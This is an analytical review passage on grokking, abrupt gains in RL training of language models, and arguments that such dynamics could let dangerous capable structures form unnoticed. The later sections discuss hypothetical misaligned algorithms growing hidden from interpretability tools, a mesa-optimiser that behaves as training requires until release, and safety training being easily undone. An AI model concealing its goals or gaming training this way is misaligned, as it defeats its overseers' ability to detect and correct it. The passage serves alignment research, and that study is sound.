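### Grammar and phrases seen before

Muckatira and colleagues built the missing split by searching the training text. They used BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%.

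A pair counted as exposed if either version of its key phrase appeared word for word in the training text. The key phrase is the shortest one that contains the error and the context needed to recognise it, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". All other pairs counted as unexposed and served as the validation set. The training text may well have included the same rule in other phrases, so "unexposed" applies only to the exact wording.

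They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-parameter model. The delay is the number of steps between reaching 80% on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed ones:

| Grammatical pattern | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Delay in each run (steps) |
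|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, 80% not reached |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences beginning with "There is" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

To check whether the sizes of the two groups caused the delay, Muckatira and colleagues also divided the pairs at random, 1,000 times for each run. In five of the six sets, at least two runs had a real delay longer than almost all the delays from the random divisions.

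These six sets remained from an initial 67. Muckatira and colleagues removed 19 that the model learned too early, 27 on which it never reached 80%, and six in which the error depended on the whole sentence rather than a shorter phrase. They also required at least 100 exposed pairs and a score of 80% on the unexposed ones. They then dropped the second determiner set from the main analysis because it showed no delay. The earlier steps did not select for a delay, and five of the six sets showed one, which is a high proportion. But because of the selection, the study shows only that such delays occur, not how common they are across grammar. Two sets on closely related patterns, with almost the same numbers of exposed pairs, also gave different results.

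A more serious problem is that phrases found in ordinary text tend to consist of common words, and models learn common words earlier, as Chang and colleagues found in the pretraining runs described above. The random splits don't control for this because they mix common and rare phrases. The exposed group also includes phrases that appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, so the model may have passed some of these pairs before it was trained on the phrase. The delay could therefore reflect familiar vocabulary as well as memorised phrases.

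The pattern resembles grokking only loosely. In the division run of Power and colleagues, accuracy on unseen examples lagged behind accuracy on the training examples by hundreds of thousands of steps. Here, both groups improve early in training, one a few hundred steps ahead of the other. Muckatira and colleagues call the pattern an analogue of grokking and note this difference.

The measurements fit Nanda's conjecture better. Training loss fell smoothly from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, while the grammatical patterns improved at different times. On the first determiner set, the model preferred the correct sentence in only 21% of pairs at step 100, so it was systematically choosing the wrong one. It reached 44% at step 400, 70% at step 500 and 90% by the end. The difference in log-probability between the correct and the wrong sentence also rose over these steps, from −1.87 to +3.12,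 so the improvement doesn't depend on scoring each pair as right or wrong.

A few attention heads began to attend from the word that carries the error to the earlier word that determines the correct form. The head that changed most was in an early layer for the first determiner set and in a later layer for subject-verb agreement. These patterns had grown since step 100, when training had hardly begun, which suggests new structure. However, Muckatira and colleagues did not remove the heads to test whether the model needed them. They also chose the heads by comparing step 100 with the step at which the unexposed pairs reached 80%, and that comparison can't show whether the change inside the model came before the improvement in its answers.

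On most sets, the smallest model reached 80% on unexposed pairs sooner than the largest did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity pushed it towards general patterns earlier, which would fit Nanda's remark about spare capacity. But the largest model also trained with half the learning rate, which alone could explain the difference.

### Abrupt gains in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, an automatic checker gives the attempt a reward, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Success at a task sometimes stays near zero for hundreds of steps and then rises quickly. Several papers call this grokking, but it is a phase change in the terminology used so far, and the comparison to grokking is loose because the model also fails on its training problems during the plateau.

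Such a curve can arise without any new mechanism. Take an invented model that can already produce the right solution, but does so only with probability p. One adjustable number z sets this probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is p, and following its gradient uphill gives

dz/dt = p(1 − p), and therefore dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

If the model's success rate p starts at 0.1%, it takes 905 units of time to reach 1%, another 95 to reach 10%, and only 27 more to reach 90%. The model appears stuck for most of the run and then improves abruptly, although it is only doing more often what it could already do at the start. To show that a new mechanism has formed, researchers need evidence beyond the reward curve.

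*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used problems that its model could not solve at all. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, rewritten in a new programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept robots that carry a certain pattern of coloured tape. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

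Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. When every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the gradient from that problem is zero. The claim that gradient descent points directly at highly capable cognitive structures is therefore false for a pass-or-fail reward and a model that never succeeds, because training provides no information about where a solution lies.

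Sun and colleagues got past this by first rewarding the model for each test that its program passed. This partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct. They then switched to the pass-or-fail reward, and for about 450 steps fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Success then rose rapidly, and the final model solved the whole test set.

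The partial credit rewarded progress before the full solution was within reach, as the lower terms do in the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues. It failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of correct programs stayed at zero throughout. Earlier practice on the right kind of puzzle could replace partial credit. Practice at matching colour patterns led to nearly complete success, but practice at treating colours as binary numbers, which was about equally difficult, did not.

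Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover strategies the original model could not carry out. The new behaviour is clear, but 128 failures per puzzle, or 12,800 in total, don't prove that the probability of success was zero. They are compatible with a success rate of 0.01%. Even at that rate, training would produce about 35 successes over 450 steps of 768 attempts each. Success may therefore have grown steadily from very rare to occasional during the plateau, as in the invented model. Sun and colleagues base their case on success rates, which can't show whether training created a new mechanism or strengthened a very weak one.

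In another experiment, the same model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Success on the training problems jumped to 70% at about step 200. The trained model also solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different approach. This suggests that training taught the model to combine components it already had, some of them perhaps learned in pretraining.

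In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) mathematically analyse a small transformer that has to apply a sequence of L operations in the right order. One part of the transformer already carries out each operation perfectly and is kept fixed. Training changes only the attention layer, which must learn what operation comes next. They proved that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the gradient at the start of training becomes exponentially small once L passes a critical length.

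A simplified calculation shows why long problems provide little useful gradient at first, and why easier problems help. If the model picks the right operation half the time, it completes five steps with probability 0.5⁵, or 3%, but twenty steps only about once in a million attempts. It can therefore learn from five-step problems. Once this practice has raised its accuracy to 90% per step, it completes twenty steps 12% of the time, and the longer problems begin to provide a useful gradient too. A hundred steps would still succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts.

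In Huang and colleagues' theory, a training set with closely spaced levels of difficulty produces steady progress, while large gaps produce long plateaus followed by jumps. They saw the same pattern when they trained language models to multiply numbers of different lengths. The small transformer forms a new rule for choosing the next operation, but all the operations that the rule uses already existed.

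Studies of language models' internals conflict on whether training creates new mechanisms. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) traced circuits in several families of reasoning models and reports new, specialised attention heads after training. GRPO activated relatively few heads at a time and kept or dropped them as the reward changed, while training on worked examples added heads that remained. This is the most direct evidence here for new mechanisms, but a head that newly contributes to a circuit may have had much the same function before and only received more weight.

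*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the other side. It finds that a model's weights move along a nearly straight line during reinforcement learning, and infers that training mainly amplifies ways of reasoning that dominate from the earliest stages. But a straight line does not rule out a new mechanism. In the invented network with a memorised answer and a two-part mechanism, v₁ and v₂ start equal and stay equal, so together they follow a straight line while building a mechanism that was almost absent at the start.

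*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly changed the format of its model's answers. Adjusting the original model's internal activations, without training, raised accuracy under strict marking from 5% to 19%, about as much as reinforcement learning did (18%). The original model evidently had most of this ability already. During a longer run, the share of answers in the expected format rose from 11% to 98%, while accuracy under lenient marking rose only from 30% to 41%. An earlier plateau in the same project occurred because the learning rate had been falling on a fixed schedule, and progress resumed when the researchers held it constant.

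*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviewed results on mathematical reasoning and concluded that reinforcement learning does more than amplify methods a model already has, but does not reliably produce new ones. About a third of the results reported that the model could solve problems it had previously failed even with many attempts. These gains were most dependable when a checker could grade partial solutions and the original model's accuracy was not close to chance or to perfect. Both conditions provide a useful training signal from the start, which the DELTA model lacked until it received partial credit.

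## The argument from grokking to highly capable structures

Most of the arguments that extend grokking to powerful AI systems date from 2022 and 2023, when the detailed evidence came almost entirely from small networks. The arguments appeared as forum posts, often with warnings that they were speculative, and some of the best objections are in the comments.

### A second algorithm that forms unnoticed

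Mikhail Samin's remark about the gradient was one step in a longer argument he made in a 2022 comment. He starts from the view that many possible designs for a superhuman AI would kill everyone and far fewer would not. Many of the dangerous designs would score well on a wide range of training objectives. Samin suspects that once a network contains such a design, gradient descent will hardly change the design's goals. The network's behaviour also gives little evidence about those goals until the design contributes substantially to that behaviour. If the gradient points at capable structures from the start, a dangerous design could begin to form long before anyone has reason to look for it.

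Samin marked two of these steps as uncertain: that gradient descent would leave the goals alone, and that the gradient points at capable structures immediately. Samin had written the post under discussion for two readers with similar intuitions and acknowledged that it did not fully justify some of its claims.

The 2023 post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* sets out Samin's evidence from grokking. A loss landscape treats each setting of a network's weights as a location and the loss there as its height, and a basin is a low region surrounded by higher ground. On Samin's reading of work by Nanda and colleagues, the network built a memorising algorithm and a general one at the same time, because the gradient pointed mostly towards memorisation but also, from the first step, slightly towards the general algorithm. Samin argues that this refutes a common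 picture of training, in which a network rolls into the basin of the memorising algorithm, moves around the bottom and eventually stumbles on a path to the general one.

Nanda and colleagues' main progress measures show the general circuit growing only after memorisation. Later studies found traces of it earlier, but not at the first step of training.

The mathematics of gradient flow explains how a small component of the gradient could steadily move the weights while barely affecting the loss curve. The loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², the sum of the squares of the gradient's components. If one component is a tenth of the gradient's total length, the weights move in that direction at a tenth of their total speed, but this movement accounts for only a hundredth of the fall in the loss.

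Samin suggests picturing the landscape as the sum of two basins, one for each algorithm. An observer mostly notices the wider one, while gradient descent may be going down both. As a formula, this would be

L(m, g) = A(m) + B(g),

where m stands for the weights of the memorising algorithm and g for those of the general one. In such a landscape, the growth of one has no effect on the growth of the other. But two algorithms that answer the same training questions don't have a loss of this form, because the error depends on their combined output. In the invented network with the loss ½(1 − m − 0.1g)², the lookup table removed the error and the general rule stopped growing at a tenth of its useful strength. Samin allows for this by requiring that the two algorithms not interfere too much, and a great deal depends on that condition.

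Samin speculates that an algorithm with other goals might build up the whole time a well-behaved one produces the outputs, if it can reach a lower loss. This could happen even if alignment researchers shape the loss landscape to give a simple, well-behaved algorithm a very large basin, hoping that training stays in it. Interpretability tools might not distinguish the early stages of the other algorithm from noise. In Samin's example, 2% of the activity of a neuron that seems to tell cats from dogs goes toward planning to kill people.

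Samin presents this as an addition to the sharp left turn, Nate Soares's term for a hypothetical point at which an AI system's capabilities suddenly extend to many new domains while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. In Samin's version, a different algorithm that was never aligned takes over, whereas in the usual version the system's abilities outgrow its alignment.

Samin answers "Maybe" when asked whether the finding generalises, because large language models have too few weights for their data, whereas the modular-addition network had far more than it needed. This difference strengthens the argument in one way and weakens it in another. A language model never fits its data completely, so the error that drives new structures remains, whereas it disappears once a network has memorised its data. But a language model has no weights to spare, so a half-built structure that contributes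 almost nothing has to compete for them with skills that lower the loss immediately.

### What counts as a basin

One commenter objected that a network can't be in two basins at once. The commenter used a stricter definition of a basin from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weights produce the same function. Under this definition, all points in a basin implement the same algorithm, including its intermediate steps, and differ only by internal symmetries, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections. The network therefore enters a different basin every time training adds or removes an elementary piece of circuitry. It would pass through dozens of basins between memorisation and grokking, and reach the broad basin of the general algorithm only at the end.

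This disagreement is largely about the meaning of "algorithm". Under the strict definition, every mixture of lookup table and general rule is a separate algorithm, so the title of Samin's post is false. But both sides agree that the network added pieces of the general algorithm while the memorising one still determined its answers, and Samin's warning depends only on that. Another commenter suggested keeping the landscape of singular learning theory but not labelling each low point with a single algorithm.

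Other replies concerned mode connectivity, the finding that paths of low loss often join the final weights of separately trained networks. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues asked whether such paths also join networks that use different mechanisms. They counted two networks' mechanisms as similar if both networks ignore the same changes to the input. They found that if no straight path of low loss joins two networks, they use dissimilar mechanisms.

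One commenter took this as evidence against Samin, since it seemed to show that realistic models share a basin only if they generalise in similar ways. Another replied that the result is about straight lines between networks. Lubana and colleagues easily found curved low-loss paths between networks with different mechanisms, and there is no reason to expect training to follow a straight line.

A commenter also found a gap in the theoretical argument that such curved paths must exist. The argument relied on earlier proofs that assumed a single solution, apart from reorderings of the neurons, so there would be no different mechanisms to connect. The commenter eventually concluded that a theorem by Nguyen (2019) fills the gap, but only for networks with a layer of two neurons per training example. Nanda and colleagues' network had 512 neurons and about 3,830 training examples, so it would have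 needed roughly 15 times as many neurons.

Their run provides an example that doesn't depend on the theorem. The training loss stayed low from the end of memorisation until the network generalised, so training itself followed a low-loss path between two very different mechanisms.

Basins are more useful for asking which solution training favours in the long run. As *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* explains, researchers regard a broad basin as simple because it takes up more of the space of possible weights and so takes fewer bits to locate. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) applies a related measure to grokking in small networks. Its title uses the language that Samin criticises, but a theory of which basin training favours is compatible with the network building its solution gradually.

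### When an optimiser is cheaper than a memorised policy

In December 2022, the LessWrong user orthonormal described in *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* how grokking could lead to one kind of capable structure, a mesa-optimiser. This is a trained network, or part of one, that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Its objective may differ from the one that training rewards.

The argument begins with a reinforcement learner that has memorised the best action for every situation in a complex environment. A circuit that notices regularities and makes plans could be much simpler than this memorised policy. At first it might find the best action only in a limited set of situations, S. Handing those situations over to it still makes the network simpler if

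complexity of the memorised policy on S > complexity of the optimiser + complexity of specifying S.

Suppose that each memorised action takes 20 bits, the optimiser 10,000 bits and the description of S another 1,000. The optimiser then takes fewer bits than memorisation if S contains more than 550 situations. Once the network has the optimiser, handling another set adds only the bits for that set's description. If that is also 1,000 bits, the threshold falls to 50 situations. An optimiser learned for one set would therefore spread easily to others.

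Training selects this circuit only for matching the memorised policy, so its preferences in other situations are arbitrary. If it is far better than what it replaces, it may have spare capacity. It might then work out how training selects it and behave as training requires until developers release the product. Orthonormal expects the circuit to have a large advantage over what it replaces, by analogy with human evolution, in which a species that could only just accumulate culture soon far exceeded the abilities natural selection had given it.

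LawrenceC, another LessWrong user, replied that grokking doesn't provide a mechanism for this, because the set-ups that produce it differ in important ways from the training of large language models. LawrenceC thinks grokking hints at a more basic idea, that simple general solutions often exist but need many components to fit together before they work, and that regularisation favours them once there is enough data.

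The inequality has the same limitation, because it compares two finished solutions and doesn't establish whether gradient descent can get from one to the other. In the two-step inference task of Wang, Yue and colleagues, the general solution was more compact but took far longer to learn. Weight decay also penalises large weights rather than long descriptions, so a planner that takes few bits to describe may still require large weights.

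### Why general circuits might receive more gradient

Quintin Pope (2022) proposed in *Hypothesis*, months before anyone had reverse-engineered a grokking network, that gradient descent would favor general circuits because more of the training examples reinforce them. A circuit that stores the answer to one question improves only when that question comes up, and training on all the others tends to degrade it. A circuit that answers two questions gets twice the reinforcement. Pope calls a circuit more general if it gets more training examples right, so one lookup table can be more general than another even if neither works on unseen examples.

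Suppose that strengthening a circuit slightly helps with a fraction f of the training examples, and helps each by an amount s. The average push on the circuit is then roughly proportional to f·s. With 3,830 training examples, a single lookup entry has f = 1/3,830. If its s is 1, a circuit that helps with every example gets the same push with an s of only 0.00026. A general circuit that barely works can therefore grow as fast as any one entry, although the entries grow in parallel and may fit the data first. But if a missing part reduces the circuit's s to zero, it gets no push, however many examples there are.

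Pope offered the hypothesis as an alternative to an explanation by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. According to Shah, memorising functions are so complicated that gradient descent reaches only about 95% confidence in the right answers. The weights then move mostly at random until they reach the general solution, and confidence quickly rises to 99%. Pope objected that the change in Power and colleagues' division run looks quick only because the graph has a logarithmic time axis. In Pope's reading, validation accuracy rose between about step 30,000 and step 800,000, which is three quarters of the run.

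Shah answered that gradients are tiny once a network gets its training examples right, so even a direct move to the general solution would be slow. If so, raising the learning rate after grokking has begun should speed it up. Tom Lieberum tried this on modular addition, and a tenfold increase reduced the number of steps the improvement took from about 1,700 to 150.

Further experiments were less favourable. When Pope raised the learning rate tenfold after 1,000 steps, the network never reached high validation accuracy, but with a fiftyfold increase it reached it sooner than normal. In both cases training accuracy first dropped to the level of validation accuracy, and then the two rose together. In Lieberum's runs on the permutation group S5, no increase helped. On modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well when used from the start, but destroyed the network's progress when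 Lieberum introduced it midway. Shah accepted that the prediction had failed.

Reverse engineering later produced evidence against part of each account. The general circuit for modular addition grew steadily during the plateau, which does not fit random movement. Nanda and colleagues describe rotations that formed alongside the memorised answers, whereas Pope had expected small lookup circuits to merge into larger and larger ones.

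Shah also suggested, more importantly for large models, that modular arithmetic may have only two useful solutions, memorisation and the true rule. In other tasks, a network can combine a few narrow circuits into a slightly broader one, and performance improves smoothly. If language works like this, gradient descent can reach general mechanisms more easily, but they are less likely to form unnoticed, because each step improves the model's answers.

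### The analogy with evolution

Many arguments for the sharp left turn also rely on the evolutionary analogy that orthonormal uses. Evolution slowly built human brains, those brains learned much faster than evolution did, and humans soon had abilities that evolution never selected for. By analogy, gradient descent would build something inside a network that improves much faster than gradient descent itself.

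Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sharp rise in human capabilities had a special cause. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die because they pass on little besides their genes. Culture let humans pass on much more of what they learned. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

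AI training has no comparable reserve. To create one, a developer would have to give an inner learner about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, leave it unsupervised and then delete nearly everything it had learned. In practice, developers use most of their computing power to train one large model directly.

Pope allows that progress could be rapid, since AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new training data for themselves. But humans developed such a broad range of abilities because culture steadily expanded what they could learn from, so the analogy gives no reason to expect AI systems to suddenly become more general without a matching expansion of their training data.

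This weakens orthonormal's case for a large advantage over the existing algorithm. It has less effect on Samin's 2023 argument, which relies on grokking, not on human evolution. It also leaves open whether a mechanism can grow unnoticed at an ordinary pace.

### Four conditions for the transfer claim

In the 2022 exchange, the commenter who replied to Samin asked for a concrete story of the sharp left turn. The commenter complained that alignment researchers often describe failures so abstractly that nobody can tell which sequence of events they have in mind. A useful account would name a mechanism, such as circuits that compute their results sooner gaining more control over the network. Samin answered that people who expect a training process to succeed need a concrete story, while those who expect it to fail do not.

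That is a fair reply to someone who proposes to build a superhuman system, but it does not help the transfer claim, which is itself a prediction about what training does. For gradient descent to treat a highly capable structure as it treats the rule for modular addition, four things have to be true:

- A compact general mechanism exists that the network can implement.
- Its parts lower the loss before the whole is complete.
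- The training data carry information about it.
- It costs less than the narrow skills it would replace.

Researchers knew beforehand that a compact rule existed for modular addition, but nobody has written one down for general reasoning or planning. Large networks can have a very wide range of abilities, as current models do, but many separate mechanisms could produce that range. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) expect the algorithms inside networks to often behave like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb.

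Only some parts of a planner would be useful before the rest exist. A planner needs at least a model of what actions lead to, a way to generate options and a way to compare their outcomes. The model of consequences is useful by itself, because it helps to predict how a story or an experiment continues. A mechanism for comparing options is of little use until there are options to compare. Gradient descent could then build a planner in stages, as with the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, but it would start with general-purpose parts that many other mechanisms also use. It would therefore be misleading to describe gradient descent as "immediately pointing" at the whole structure. If there is no reward until the whole task succeeds, as with the pass-or-fail reward on Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles, there may be no gradient at all.

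The data condition is easier to meet in a weak form than in the form the argument needs. Samin proposes that a network may start to implement any algorithm whose predictions share information with the gradient. Text by people who reason and plan certainly contains information about reasoning and planning, but the argument also needs that text to distinguish the general mechanism from simpler approximations. In Turnbull and Simon's work, a learner that had picked up only averages and variances looked as if it had found the general solution. Even after grokking, the two-step network of Wang, Yue and colleagues couldn't combine facts that had never appeared as part of a combination in training.

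Orthonormal's inequality expresses the cost condition, which favours general mechanisms more as the number of tasks grows. Large models train on an enormous number of tasks, which is probably the best argument for the transfer claim. However, a planner that has to consider many steps in succession may not fit into a single pass through a network with a fixed number of layers. Narrow skills can also be more accurate on common cases, and then training favours keeping them even after a general mechanism exists.

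### Capability and goals

Grokking provides even less evidence about what a capable structure would aim at. The general solutions for modular addition may differ internally, as the Clock and the Pizza do, but they all give the same answer to every sum. Two capable systems, by contrast, could act alike in every training situation and pursue different goals elsewhere. Their training loss would be the same, so it could not favour either, and the outcome would depend on factors such as the starting weights and how efficiently the network can implement each solution.

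Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory to show how cost could decide against the intended goals. In Bayesian inference, where a learner spreads its belief over all possible weights, the most favoured region after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n·ℓ + λ·log n,

where ℓ is the region's loss per example and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Suppose that an aligned solution has a loss lower by 0.01 but a λ higher by 20. The simpler, misaligned solution is then favoured as long as n/log n is below 2,000, or up to about 20,000 examples. After that the aligned one is favoured.

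Samin worries about a misaligned algorithm that reaches a lower loss than the aligned one, whereas Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about one that has a higher loss but is simpler. More data would help against the second danger but not the first. The theory describes Bayesian inference, not gradient descent, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues (2025) in which transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as the theory suggests. In that work the simpler solution was the general one, so we can't judge from simplicity alone whether a solution is the one the model's designers wanted.

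The commenter in the 2022 exchange also disputed the claim that early behaviour gives hardly any evidence about later goals. The commenter argued that watching a five-year-old can reveal something about the goals the child will have as an adult, though interpreting the behaviour takes skill, and that an AI system that improves itself would presumably do so to serve the goals it already has.

The modular-addition network partly supports Samin's point, since its answers during the plateau gave almost no sign of the rule it was building. But weights with no influence on the outputs receive no gradient from the loss. Anything that the training data build up must therefore affect the outputs at least slightly, in a direction that lowers the loss, even if nobody knows where to look for the effect. During training, a hidden planner's effect would have to help with the training task, which limits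 what the planner could do then but not what it might do later.

Other evidence raises a concern that doesn't depend on grokking. *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity* reports that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a network joined to its original version by a straight path of low loss, and doesn't remove the network's reliance on misleading cues. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite researchers who easily undid the effects of safety training. Training meant to change a model's aims may therefore leave much of the underlying mechanism unchanged.

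Pope is more optimistic. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference between any of them. That forecast is about changes engineers make between models, not about a structure that forms during a single run. He also makes an exception for techniques that depend on details of a model's internal structure, such as mechanistic interpretability. In Samin's scenario the outputs look harmless, so researchers would have to rely on those techniques.
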